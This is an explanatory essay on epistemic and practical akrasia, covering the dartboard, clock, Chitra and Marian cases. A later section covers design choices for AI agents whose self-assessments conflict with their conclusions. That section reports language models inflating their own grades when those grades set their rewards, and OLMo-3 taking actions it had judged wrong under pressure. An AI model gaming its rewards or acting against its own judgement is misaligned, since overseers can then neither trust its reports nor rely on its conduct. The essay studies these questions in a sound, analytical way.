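Suppose the dart had hit (3,4) instead. You could not have told that point apart from (3,3), (3,5), (2,4) or (4,4). Of these five points, only (3,4) is in the ring, so your evidence would have supported Ring only to 0.2. The same is true of the other three neighbours of (3,3).

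| Where the dart may have landed | Your credence | Is Ring true? | Support for Ring if it landed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | 0.2 | No | 0.8 |
| One of the four neighbours | 0.8 | Yes | 0.2 |

You are therefore 0.8 confident in Ring, and also 0.8 confident that your evidence supports only 0.2 confidence in Ring. This is akratic, although you have made no mistake in your reasoning.

The conflict arises because you don't know what your evidence is. Horowitz follows Timothy Williamson in counting only what you know as evidence. When the dart is at (3,3), you know that it is at one of five particular points. But for all you can tell, it is at (3,4), and then your evidence would be that it is at one of a different set of five. You could know exactly how strongly each possible body of evidence supports Ring and still not know which body of evidence you have. Smithies's accessibility thesis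 rules this out.

The example also requires you to have some doubt about your own judgement. Your evidence would support Ring to 0.8 only if the dart landed at (3,3). If you noticed that you were 0.8 confident of Ring, and were sure that you had responded perfectly to your evidence, you could work out that the dart was at (3,3) and that Ring was false.

Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, discusses a puzzle with the same structure. Imagine a clock with no numerals whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next, and which you can read only to within a minute. If the hand is at 20, you should be two-thirds confident that it is at 19 or 21. But if it were at either of those, your evidence would support only one-third confidence that it is at 19 or 21.

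### Does the evidence have to point away from the truth?

Horowitz argues that the dartboard and detective cases differ in whether the evidence is likely to guide someone towards the truth. When a file implicates a suspect, that suspect is usually guilty. Among the points you haven't ruled out on the dartboard, your evidence strongly supports Ring only where Ring is false. So you can treat low support for Ring as a sign that it is true, but Sam has no reason to treat low support for Lucy's guilt as a sign that she did it.

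Hawthorne and colleagues reply that akrasia can be rational even when the evidence isn't expected to mislead in this way. In one of their examples, a pointer can be at any of 100 numbered positions on a circle, and you can read it to within two places. It is at 10, so you know it is somewhere from 8 to 12. The example concerns the claim that the pointer is at 8, 10, 12 or 14.

| Position | Is the claim true? | Support for the claim if the pointer is there |
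|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | 2/5 |
| 9 | No | 2/5 |
| 10 | Yes | 3/5 |
| 11 | No | 2/5 |
| 12 | Yes | 3/5 |

You should be 3/5 confident of the claim, and also 3/5 confident that your evidence makes it more likely false than true, since the evidence does so at positions 8, 9 and 11. But the evidence favours the truth at every position except 8.

This is a good counterexample to Horowitz's explanation, but the akrasia in it is mild. The claim is both true and unlikely on your evidence only at 8, so your credence that it is both is 1/5. Unlike Sam, you couldn't conclude that you had probably reached the truth in spite of your evidence.

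In a three-dimensional version, you can tell where an object is to within one unit, so you know that it is inside a sphere of radius 1. About 66 per cent of that sphere's volume is more than 0.7 units from the centre. If the object were in this outer shell, the sphere of positions you couldn't rule out would lie mostly outside the original one. You therefore know that the object is in the original sphere, but should be about 66 per cent confident that your evidence makes this less likely than not.

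### Berto's drug and Chitra's sandwich

The dartboard case depends on a strict view of what evidence is, but Christensen offers two cases that don't. In one, a philosophy student called Berto is testing a drug that makes people judge valid arguments invalid and invalid ones valid, while still feeling clear-headed. He has watched videos of himself confidently getting such problems wrong. This time he has taken a placebo without knowing it, and he is looking at an argument that is in fact valid.

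1. Berto works through the argument correctly, and it looks valid to him.
2. Because he thinks he has taken the drug, he concludes that the argument is invalid.
3. He accepts a theory on which a rational person in his position assesses the argument correctly and then reverses the verdict to allow for the drug.
4. Since he thinks the argument is invalid, he thinks that a rational person would have seen this, reversed it, and ended up believing that the argument was valid.
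5. He therefore thinks that his own belief, that the argument is invalid, is irrational.

Berto can explain why he keeps this belief. He thinks that the drug made him misread the argument and that he then corrected for the mistake. He regards his belief as irrational but probably true.

Christensen's other student, Chitra, has teachers who say that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational. They admit that beliefs based on past experience are usually true, but deny that they are rational. They are the experts, and they answer every objection she raises. At lunchtime she is very confident that her sandwich will nourish her, because all her earlier ones did, but she is also confident that this confidence is irrational.

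Both students have reason to think that in their situation a belief can be irrational but still likely to be true. Anya, Christensen's tired medical resident, has no such reason, because when she learns that she probably miscalculated a dose, she also learns that the dose is probably wrong. Christensen concludes that her belief is irrational because she ignores a sign that it is false, not because it is akratic.

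He also uses these cases to answer Lasonen-Aarnio's claim that akratic people show bad dispositions even when their beliefs are rational. Chitra's attitude to sandwiches does not suggest that, if she later became a doctor, she would ignore a warning that she had calculated a dose while exhausted.

Titelbaum and Smithies would object that Chitra can't be fully rational in accepting a false theory of rationality. Christensen replies that even an ideal thinker can't know by reflection alone that her mind is working properly, so she can have reason to doubt conclusions she reached that way. He adds that if accepting the theory is a flaw, Chitra's akrasia isn't a second flaw. If she stopped expecting her sandwich to nourish her, she would no longer be akratic, but she would still have the false theory.

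Another reason to doubt the example of Chitra is that she thinks her past meals make it very likely that the sandwich will nourish her. If "my evidence supports this" means "my evidence makes this likely to be true", she judges that her evidence supports her belief, so she isn't akratic in that sense. Christensen has shown that someone can reasonably hold a belief she calls irrational, but it is less clear that he has shown she can reasonably hold one that she thinks her evidence makes unlikely.

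### False theories of rationality and of belief

Hawthorne and colleagues describe further cases of people who reasonably accept false theories. In one, a person trusts the philosopher Peter Unger, who tells her that knowledge is unachievable. She also accepts his view that a belief is rational only if the believer has reasons for it, and that only things the believer knows can be reasons. She concludes that none of her beliefs is rational, but keeps them.

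Another person has a false theory of belief, which leads her into a harmless case of omissive akrasia. She is 79 per cent confident that the Yankees will reach the World Series, and she knows she should be exactly that confident. She thinks 75 per cent confidence is enough for belief, but the true threshold is 80. She therefore judges that she ought to believe the Yankees will get there, and doesn't realise that by the correct standard she doesn't believe it.

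A defender of the enkratic principle could exclude the baseball fan by limiting the principle to people who know what they believe. That limit wouldn't exclude Unger's follower, who knows what she believes and what she thinks of that belief. The best counterexamples are therefore those in which people reasonably accept a false theory of rationality.

In *The Value of Incoherence* (2024), Claire Field goes further and argues that such combinations are valuable in settings where people can easily acquire justified false beliefs about what rationality requires. Chitra's case shows the appeal of this view. If she had to make her beliefs cohere while still trusting her teachers, she would have to give up every expectation she had formed from experience because of one bad theory.

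### Weaker principles

Some philosophers allow people to be uncertain about what rationality requires but still want people's beliefs to respect it. Under a principle called Rational Reflection, your credence in a claim should be *x* on the supposition that the rational credence in it is exactly *x*. The dartboard is a counterexample. Of the five points you haven't ruled out, the rational credence in Ring would be 0.2 only at the four neighbours, and Ring is true at all four. So on the supposition that the rational credence in Ring is 0.2, you should be certain of Ring, whereas the principle requires a credence of 0.2.

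McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects to using the clock against Rational Reflection, arguing that ideal agents make only random errors, not systematic ones. Even if this saves the principle for ideal agents, people reading a real clock or dartboard may still need a different principle.

Elga's revised principle is that, on the supposition that certain credences are rational, your credence in a claim should match the one they give it on that same supposition. Suppose that the rational credences are those suited to a dart at (3,4). They give Ring only 0.2, but they give it 1 on the supposition that they *are* the rational ones, because that supposition implies that the dart is at (3,4). Your own credence in Ring on the same supposition is also 1, so the principle permits your attitudes.

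Kevin Dorst thinks this is too permissive. Under his principle, Simple Trust, your credence in a claim should be at least *x* on the supposition that the rational credence in it is at least *x*. This allows uncertainty about what is rational but rules out the attitudes in the dartboard case. If the rational credence in Ring is at least 0.8, the dart must have hit (3,3), so Ring is false and your credence in Ring on that supposition should be 0.

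A simple bet supports Dorst here. Suppose a friend offers you an even-money bet on Ring after every throw, and you accept whenever your evidence makes Ring more likely than not. You accept only when the dart lands at (3,3), where Ring is false, so you lose every bet you accept. A defender of the dartboard has to say that it was reasonable to expect to win each of those bets. That may be true, but this result is a good reason to doubt that evidence ever works quite as the example assumes.

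Christensen replies to Dorst with the example of Chitra, whose beliefs also violate Simple Trust. Suppose she is 0.95 confident that her sandwich will nourish her, and 0.8 confident that the rational credence is at most 0.7. An equivalent form of Simple Trust requires her own credence to be at most 0.7 on the supposition that the rational credence is. Even if she is certain that the sandwich will nourish her on the supposition that the rational credence is higher than 0.7, her overall credence can be no higher than 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76. To satisfy Dorst's principle, she would have to become much less confident that the sandwich will nourish her, or distrust her teachers. Christensen says that people who can be reasonably mistaken about rationality can also reasonably think that rationality is a poor guide to truth.

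Dorst also argues that people like Berto would have no reason to gather evidence, since they expect rational beliefs based on it to be false. Christensen answers that if Berto could win a prize for judging an argument correctly, he should look at it first, and then give the opposite of the answer that seems right. He would expect to win, because he would act on what he thinks is true rather than on what he thinks it would be rational to believe. This is a good answer for Berto, but not for the dartboard, where you would lose by acting on the credence your evidence actually supports.

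### Salow and the red wall

In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow accepts that someone's evidence can support an akratic combination, but denies that she could rationally hold it. He is defending externalism, the view that people can't always tell by reflection what evidence they have.

Suppose you know that you are looking either at a red wall in normal light or at a white wall under red light. On Salow's externalist view, if the wall is red, the fact that it is red can be part of your evidence. But suppose it is actually white. Then your evidence is only that it looks red, which, say, supports its being red to degree 0.9. You can't tell which situation you are in, so you give a credence of 0.9 to the wall being red, in which case the support would be 1, and 0.1 to its being white, in which case the support is 0.9. Your best estimate of the support is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which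 is higher than your credence of 0.9. Salow shows that the gap can be far larger in other cases.

His solution is that what people mean by "evidence" depends on which possibilities they take seriously. If you take the red light seriously, you won't count the wall's being red as evidence until you have checked the lighting. You haven't checked, so you know your evidence is only that the wall looks red. You think this supports a credence of 0.9, and that is the credence you have. If you don't take the red light seriously, you believe that the wall is red and that your evidence includes this fact. You are wrong on both points, but you aren't akratic. If you tried to follow your evidence by admitting that the wall might be white, you would start using a stricter standard of evidence, and the conflict would disappear.

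This account of the red wall is attractive to anyone who accepts that the meaning of "evidence" shifts in this way. But Salow sees no obvious way to extend it to cases that depend on imprecise judgement, such as the dartboard, or to cases of misleading evidence about what supports what, such as Chitra's. He thinks externalists may have other ways of dealing with those cases.

### Luna's hands

Luzon argues that nobody should ever be akratic. Luna is a new philosophy student whose professor presents sceptical arguments as if they were flawless. She comes to believe that she shouldn't believe she has hands, but she keeps seeing them and can't stop believing she has them. She is much like Unger's follower.

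Luzon considers what would happen if Luna combined her two beliefs into "I have hands, but my evidence doesn't support this".

1. If the combined claim is true, her evidence doesn't support the claim that she has hands. It then can't support the combined claim either, because evidence for a conjunction supports both its parts.
2. If her evidence does support the combined claim, it supports the claim that she has hands. The second half of the combined claim is then false, so the whole is false.
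3. The combined claim therefore can't be both true and supported by her evidence, and Luna can easily come to know this.
4. Nobody ought to believe something if they can easily know that it can't be both true and supported by their evidence.
5. Therefore Luna ought not to believe the combined claim.

Luzon defends step 4 by saying that we value evidential support because it guides us to the truth, which it could not do if it supported claims we knew it could support only when they were false. Luzon then gets from the conjunction to akrasia by adding that if Luna ought not to believe the conjunction, she ought not to believe both of its parts.

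The dartboard case fits the first three steps exactly. Your evidence strongly supports "Ring is true, but my evidence doesn't support it" only when the dart is at (3,3), and then the claim is false. Horowitz treats this as a reason to make an exception. Luzon denies that evidential support could work this way and says the assumptions behind the clock puzzle are unmotivated. The losing bets support Luzon's position.

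Luzon's argument is less convincing in Chitra's case. On this argument, she must give up one of two beliefs. It would be absurd for her to stop expecting food to nourish her, so she would have to reject what her teachers say about rationality, however good their credentials. Luzon accepts that evidence can never support both halves of an akratic combination. A reader who thinks experts can mislead us about rationality, as they can about anything else, will probably reject step 4.

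### How much does this resemble ignoring a warning?

The akratic engineer can't use any of these defences. She judges that her strain readings show the bridge is unsafe, which is a reason to think her belief in its safety is false. She has no reason to expect the gauges to mislead her, and no theory on which good evidence about bridges has little to do with whether they stand.

She might imitate Chitra by saying that her confidence fails the official standard, but that confidence like hers usually turns out to be right. This could be a good reply if she had a long record of bridges that gave similar readings and stood for decades. But then she would be judging that her evidence as a whole supports her belief, so she would no longer be akratic. Without such a record, she has no reason to think the reply is true.

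Hawthorne and colleagues describe one detective, Sam, who might reasonably keep his belief after a warning. Sam remembers that nine of ten suspects have alibis and that Lucy doesn't. Alex tells him that in about half of such cases he has mixed up who had an alibi. They argue that the warning casts no doubt on any particular memory, so Lucy is still probably guilty, even though Sam's evidence may make it likely that he doesn't know all ten facts. This is hard to accept, because if Sam mixes up the alibis half the time, there is a good chance that Lucy has one and someone else doesn't, and he should be much less confident that she is the thief.

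Lo Guercio (2018), in *Moderate Epistemic Akrasia*, argues that it is irrational to keep a belief while being committed to neutrality on whether the evidence supports it. He accepts that someone who merely has no view about her evidence may be rational. A driver who believes that a bridge is safe and has never wondered why may therefore be rational, but his argument does apply to an engineer who believes the same after studying the readings and declaring it an open question whether they support her belief.

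Of the harmless cases, the baseball fan's is the most likely to occur among people who receive warnings. A reader might be exactly as confident of a warning as she thinks she should be, and wrongly think that this amounts to believing it. She is omissively akratic, but she can still use her confidence to decide what to do about the warning.

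## Should an AI system give up every conclusion that it judges unjustified?

Sam, the sleepy detective, couldn't tell an accurate warning from a misleading one, so his safest habit was to heed them all. Agolli asks what follows if one part of a reasoner can roughly tell accurate warnings from misleading ones, but the part that judges the reasoner's conclusions cannot. It is unclear whether human minds are ever divided this way, but engineers could build an AI system that is, perhaps without meaning to.

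In Agolli's main case, an AI agent examines a software library for security flaws. It traces how one function handles input from an untrusted user and correctly concludes that an attacker could use the function to run commands that the library should block. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one have usually been defective, though it hasn't found a mistake in this investigation, which contains none. The agent has a component that judges whether its conclusions are justified, which Agolli calls its *self-assessment*. This component has good reason to trust the evaluator and accepts the warning, but the agent still believes that the flaw is real. If these states really are a belief and a judgement, the agent is epistemically akratic.

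A designer could prevent this with a rule that withdraws any conclusion the system judges unjustified in its self-assessment. Agolli calls this rule a *veto*. It implements the narrow-scope reading of the enkratic principle, and not everyone who condemns akrasia would support it. Titelbaum, for example, would say that the agent should correct its self-assessment and keep its conclusion.

The best argument for the veto is that if warnings are usually right, an agent that can't identify the exceptions will do better by always giving way than by never giving way. Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that human beings can normally develop a more selective habit, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice. Agolli replies that this depends on how a mind works, and that AI systems may work differently.

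### A thousand warned conclusions

Agolli tests the veto on an invented example in which an agent has reached a thousand conclusions and the evaluator has warned against every one. In 900 cases the warning is accurate, because the agent's reasoning was defective and its conclusion is ill-founded. In the other 100 the reasoning was sound and the conclusion is well-founded. Keeping a well-founded conclusion scores +1, keeping an ill-founded one scores −1, and dropping a conclusion scores 0. An agent that keeps everything scores 100 − 900 = −800, while one that drops everything scores 0. If these were the only options, the agent should always heed the warning.

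Now suppose the agent has an internal signal, such as a level of confidence, that usually appears when its reasoning was sound and rarely appears otherwise. The signal is present in 95 of the 100 well-founded cases and 45 of the 900 ill-founded ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = +50. The signal is 19 times as likely to appear with a well-founded conclusion as with an ill-founded one. It would have to be more than nine times as likely for following it to beat dropping everything, because ill-founded conclusions outnumber well-founded ones by nine to one.

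The self-assessment has no access to this signal or to how often the agent has been right to resist a warning. It does have other information, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed step in the reasoning. A conclusion passes the self-assessment if that check is favourable and fails otherwise.

| Signal | What the agent does | Self-assessment | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
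| Present | Keeps the conclusion | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Keeps the conclusion | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Drops the conclusion | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Drops the conclusion | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

In its self-assessment, the agent correctly approves a well-founded conclusion or rejects an ill-founded one in 38 + 2 + 44 + 836 = 920 cases. But a veto would remove the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps despite judging them unjustified, and 57 of those are well-founded. The agent would be left with 38 well-founded conclusions and one ill-founded one, and its score would fall from 50 to 37.

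A self-assessment that is right 92 per cent of the time can do this damage because the disputed cases are not representative of all the cases it assesses. Of its 920 correct verdicts, 836 concern conclusions that the agent has already dropped, where a veto changes nothing. A veto changes the outcome only when the agent has kept a conclusion, which it does mainly when its reasoning was sound. Similarly, a spellchecker may be right about nearly every word in a novel, but many of the words that a careful author has seen underlined and left alone will be names and dialect. Rejecting every warned conclusion would also give 900 correct verdicts, only 20 fewer than the self-assessment.

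Agolli acknowledges that the result depends on the scoring. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion lost two points instead of one, following the signal would score 95 − 90 = 5, while the veto would score 38 − 2 = 36. The veto does better once the penalty for a bad conclusion exceeds about 1.3 times the reward for a good one. On the other hand, the example has no penalty for dropping a true conclusion, and a security team that ignores a real flaw may suffer serious harm. The example therefore proves that a veto can make a system worse, but a designer would need to know the stakes and the quality of the signal to say whether it would do so in practice.

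The example also gives no reason to want an akratic system. If the agent could use the signal in its self-assessment, it would find that 57 of the 101 disputed conclusions are well-founded and approve them. It would then keep the same conclusions and score the same 50 points without any conflict. A 56 per cent chance of being right is also a weak basis for belief, and Agolli accepts that it need not justify believing something outright. A conclusion kept on that basis may be closer to an educated guess, though even Owens allows that guesses can be akratic.

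Agolli leaves open whether the agent's akrasia is rational. If the signal is part of the agent's evidence, and the evidence as a whole justifies the conclusion, the self-assessment is mistaken. A conciliatory philosopher can accept this and still reject the veto. If the signal is only a reliable mechanism, the agent resembles the clairvoyant Maud. BonJour and Goldman called Maud's belief unjustified and could say the same of the agent's, although the veto would still lower the agent's score.

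### Training a system to agree with itself

Designers could reward the agent during training whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, without choosing which of the two should change. But the agent can earn this reward by learning to drop the conclusions it judges unjustified, or it can learn to approve whatever conclusions it keeps, which Agolli calls an *echo*.

Agolli compares the software agent with an auditing agent, which concludes that a company has paid an invoice twice because two entries in the ledger share an identifier. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and nothing else in the records supports the conclusion. The auditing agent correctly judges its conclusion unjustified but keeps it anyway. It should give up the conclusion, whereas the software agent needs a better-informed self-assessment. The conflict between conclusion and self-assessment doesn't by itself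 show which of these cases an agent is in.

The point also holds for large numbers of cases. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions, each with 100 that are well-founded. In both groups, the self-assessment rejects every conclusion, but the agent keeps 140. Of those 140, 95 are well-founded in the first group and 45 in the second. A veto would lower the first group's score from +50 to 0 and raise the second's from −50 to 0. An echo would increase the number of correct self-assessments from 900 to 950 in the first group and reduce it from 900 to 850 in the second. A designer who knew only how often the warnings were right and how often the agent disagreed with itself couldn't tell the two groups apart.

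The same measure can get worse when the agent improves. If the auditing agent had at first approved the conclusion about the invoice when assessing its own work, and then learned to spot the error, it would disagree with itself more often until it also learned to act on the criticism.

Agolli cites experiments showing that language models that review their own answers without outside feedback change correct answers into incorrect ones more often than the reverse. They also show that when a model's own grades determine its rewards, the grades rise without a matching gain in accuracy. Self-correction can therefore fail, but Agolli notes that none of the experiments involved training a model specifically to make its beliefs and self-assessments agree.

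### Checking a conclusion without withdrawing it

In the example, letting the self-assessment force withdrawals would do harm, but its criticism still shows where to look for mistakes. Among the conclusions that the agent keeps, only one of the 39 that the self-assessment approves is ill-founded, compared with 44 of the 101 that it rejects.

Agolli shows what this is worth by supposing that the agent also reports its conclusions to other investigators. An unchecked report earns or loses one point, just as keeping a conclusion does. The agent can instead give up 0.2 points to verify a conclusion first, and it then reports only those that pass. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points, while verifying them all first would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Verifying the 39 approved conclusions would not be worthwhile, because the agent would lose 7.8 points to remove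 a single bad report. The best policy is to keep all 140 conclusions and check only the disputed ones before reporting them.

Agolli therefore proposes a principle called *Comparative Authority*. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the rejection is a reason to examine the conclusion, but not automatically a reason to withdraw it. Designers should let the self-assessment force withdrawals only if they have evidence that this would help the agent separate sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The self-assessment should also receive whatever reliable information the rest of the system uses, and keep some independent checks so that it doesn't just repeat the system's own judgements.

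In the software case, the agent could keep believing that the flaw is real while it marks the finding as contested, asks for an independent test, and waits before doing anything irreversible, such as shutting down a service that depends on the library. This separation of belief from action is the most useful part of Agolli's proposal, and a person who receives a warning can use it too. But the agent doesn't have to be akratic to benefit. Agolli points out that it would do equally well if it suspended the judgement that its conclusion was unjustified and kept the conclusion flagged for checking.

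### Do language models have information about their errors that they don't report?

Agolli's example would describe a real system only if information about the system's own mistakes affected which conclusions it kept but not its self-assessment. Researchers have found parts of this pattern in language models.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence from four small models. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states to predict whether an answer was right, and scored each method on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of general knowledge questions, the classifier scored 0.85 for one model, while asking that model whether its answer was true scored 0.74 at best. On maths problems the gap was wider, at 0.92 against 0.60. The researchers also had the models answer each question 30 times and let the classifier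 choose among the answers. This raised a model's accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question where it had shown no preference for the right answer.

This shows that the models contain information that is missing from their answers, but not that they use it. If they did, they would presumably answer correctly more often. The classifiers also learned from answers researchers had already graded. Orgad and colleagues found that when a classifier trained on one task was tested on a different kind of task, it rarely did better than a method based only on the probabilities the model gave its own words.

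Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, provide evidence that a model's confidence affects whether it keeps an answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, and measured its confidence by the probability it gave to each option. They then told it that another model, which was fictitious, had chosen the other option. When they described that model as right 60 per cent of the time, Gemma usually switched if its original confidence was below 0.92 and usually kept its answer if it was higher, with an abrupt change at that point.

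This looks like the signal in Agolli's example, but the abrupt change appeared when the experimenters had hidden the model's first answer from it, so the model was answering the question again rather than deciding whether to keep a conclusion it could see. After contrary advice, it switched in 85 per cent of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in 39 per cent when the answer was visible. Seeing the answer also made it more confident, although it had learned nothing new. Some of a model's resistance to criticism may therefore be stubbornness. The model was also too easily swayed when its answer was hidden, since contrary advice reduced its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as it should have under the rules of probability.

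Later work supports a causal link between confidence and behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal states of Gemma 3 27B to make it more or less confident, and tested whether it would answer factual questions or decline. It declined 66.5 per cent of the questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7 per cent at the highest.

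Other results from the same experiments fit Agolli's example less well. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, the confidence a model stated in words helped predict whether it would decline a question, even after they accounted for the probabilities behind its answer. What the models could report was therefore connected to what they did. In Gemma, they found no additional internal sign of correctness that affected the decision, and so no evidence of a better-informed process that the model couldn't access. But the models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning step by step, which is very different from investigating a software library.

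Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, seem to reach the opposite result. They told models that a right answer would earn one point and a wrong one would lose a stated number of points, and let them skip questions. With a penalty of ten points, a model should answer only if it is at least about 91 per cent confident. On a very hard exam with penalties of ten or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67 per cent, but it answered most questions. Its decisions matched the best policy for its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

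The two sets of results are compatible, because stated confidence can help predict which questions a model declines when it often declines, and have little effect when it almost never does. The wording of the instructions also matters. Gemma rarely declined under one version but readily declined under a paraphrase. Wang and colleagues add that a model's stated confidence may not be its real confidence. If GPT-5-mini's real confidence was higher than its stated confidence, its decisions may have been more consistent than they looked.

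### Has anyone found an akratic AI system?

Agolli accepts that no study has shown the required combination in any current system. The experiments on language models measured whether answers were correct, but a warning about reasoning concerns whether the reasoning was sound. A model can reach a true conclusion by a bad argument, and a signal that tracked only truth would lead it to keep that conclusion. The experiments also didn't show that a signal of soundness keeps guiding a model after a credible warning while the model's self-assessment can't access that signal.

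GPT-5-mini's behaviour isn't a clear case of epistemic akrasia either. A model that is 67 per cent confident, says so and then answers may have exactly the confidence it thinks it should have. The fault is in its decision to answer, so it is a better candidate for practical akrasia. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) gives a more direct example of practical akrasia. In about 19 per cent of a set of test scenarios, the model OLMo-3 took an action that it had judged wrong. The experimenters had selected these scenarios partly by how the model behaved, so the figure doesn't show how often it would do this in general. The rate was about 10 percentage points higher than in matched scenarios without the pressure.

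Before calling any system epistemically akratic, we would also need to know that it has beliefs. A language model may write "this function is exploitable" in reply to one prompt and "my analysis doesn't justify that conclusion" in reply to another. Agolli thinks this alone is no evidence of akrasia, because the model may just be producing different text for different prompts. An agent believes that the flaw is real only if it reasons from that claim as more than a hypothesis and acts on it. Its judgement that the conclusion is unjustified must also have effects, such as leading it to qualify its report or ask for a check. These requirements are close to Chislenko's test for human beliefs.

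Agolli adds an experimental test with two parts:

- Keep the warning the same and change the internal signal. The agent should become more or less willing to keep its conclusion, while its self-assessment stays the same.
- Keep the signal strong and change the evaluator's record. The self-assessment should change, while the agent still keeps its conclusion.

If a system passed both parts, its two states would have separate causes, and the conflict would be between them rather than within a single attitude expressed inconsistently. Kumaran and colleagues came close to testing the first part in 2026 by changing Gemma's confidence directly, but they didn't warn the model, and they collected its stated confidence separately, without the changes. They also found that the model's stated confidence and answer probabilities seem to draw on one richer internal state. If so, changing that state might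 also change the model's self-assessment, in which case it would fail the test.

Passing the test wouldn't show that one agent holds both attitudes. A car's fuel gauge and navigation unit also respond to separate causes, and nobody thinks the car has conflicting attitudes. The claim has to rest on how the agent uses the two attitudes in its reasoning and conduct. Even if the two states are only the outputs of separate components, Agolli's argument about design still applies. An engineer who lets one component overrule the other needs to know which is more often right when they disagree.

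## Why do people accept a conclusion and not act on it?

Marian lives beside a river. A hydrologist sends her a report showing that her house will probably flood in the next twenty years, and that a barrier across the doors would keep the water out. She tells a neighbour that the report is convincing. Two years later she still has no barrier. There are at least five possible explanations for her apparent akrasia, and only two of them involve actual akrasia.

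| Why Marian has no barrier | Akratic? | What would suggest this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't judge the evidence sufficient | No | She can say what is missing, such as a second survey, and acts once she has it |
| She judges it sufficient but doesn't believe that the house will flood | Yes, epistemically | She has no criticism of the report, but plans as if the house will stay dry, even where planning for a flood would cost her nothing |
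| She believes it and judges that she should get a barrier, but doesn't | Yes, practically | She expects the flood, and says while putting off the barrier that she is making a mistake |
| She thinks a barrier would be useless or harmful | No | She gets one as soon as someone shows her that it works |
| She accepts the risk for the sake of something else | No | She can say what she gains by it, and doesn't think she is making a mistake |

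We can test several of these explanations by changing one thing and seeing whether Marian acts. If she found the report inadequate, better evidence would persuade her to act, and if she thought barriers were useless, proof that they work would persuade her. If she preferred to spend the money on a holiday, a lower price might be enough, though it might also get an akratic person to act. More evidence wouldn't help in either akratic case, but a practically akratic Marian might be grateful if her neighbour ordered a barrier for her.

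People can find evidence insufficient without being careless. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, argue that strategic motives might explain why years of scientific reports have not made people sufficiently aware of climate risks. In their model, an expert who cares about everyone's welfare reports on the damage people are doing to a shared resource, but can't prove her report is true. Listeners who know she wants them all to cut back have some reason to suspect her of exaggerating. Marian might likewise admire the hydrologist's report and still find its evidence insufficient.

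### Acting against one's judgement

Davidson had trouble explaining how Marian could judge that getting a barrier would be better and intentionally do without one, because he accepted two principles that seem to rule this out. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set them out roughly as follows:

1. If a person wants to do one thing more than another, believes that she can do either, and intentionally does one of them, she does the one she wants more.
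2. If she judges without qualification that one thing is better than another, she wants to do it more.

Together these imply that nobody intentionally does what she judges, without qualification, to be worse. Davidson's solution was that the akratic person's judgement is qualified. Marian judges that getting a barrier is better *in light of everything she has considered*. This is a claim about what her reasons support, and she can accept it without drawing the unqualified conclusion that it is better. Instead she thinks of a dull hour on the telephone and concludes from that alone that it would be better not to bother. She breaks what Davidson called the principle of continence, which requires people to act on all the considerations available to them. The notes compare it to the principle that people should believe what their total evidence supports.

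On Davidson's account, practical akrasia is very like omissive epistemic akrasia, because in both cases a person accepts that her reasons as a whole support a conclusion but doesn't draw it. But he also implies that, as Marian puts the telephone down, she thinks she is doing the better thing. Tenenbaum notes that many philosophers reject this, and that some think a person can act against even her unqualified judgement. They seem right, because people sometimes say "this is a mistake" while making it, and mean it without qualification.

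### Putting it off

Philosophers have usually treated akrasia and weakness of will as the same thing. But Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines weakness of will as unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the desires it was meant to resist. He imagines a man who is convinced that all the arguments favour giving up meat but goes on eating it. The man is weak-willed if he keeps vowing to stop and gives in whenever he sees a steak, but akratic without being weak-willed if he cheerfully says he has never intended to stop.

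A person can also be weak-willed without being akratic, if the steak makes him change his mind about what is best. Holton thinks this typically happens when people give in to temptation, whereas addicts often act against a judgement they still hold, according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. May and Holton later concluded from experiments on how people use the phrase "weakness of will" that neither definition captures its ordinary meaning, which depends on a variety of factors (*What in the world is weakness of will?*).

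Holton's account helps explain why people don't act on warnings, because it shows how they can put something off for ever. His smoker wants to give up soon, but whenever someone offers him a cigarette he wants that one more, and no single cigarette will do him much harm. So he can always give up after the next one. Marian can put off ordering the barrier in the same way, because one more day without it adds very little to her risk. Resolving to order it on Saturday would help by making one day matter. Holton cites evidence that resolutions are far less effective when people haven't decided how to carry them out. But many people who accept a warning never make a resolution, so they have none to abandon. If Marian thinks all along that she should order the barrier but never resolves to do it, she is like the cheerful meat-eater.

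Unlike Holton, Radoilska, in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*, treats akrasia as the central one of the two failures, and the weakness he describes as an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it. On this view, Marian would resolve to order the barrier on Saturday because she knew she was likely to go against her own judgement.

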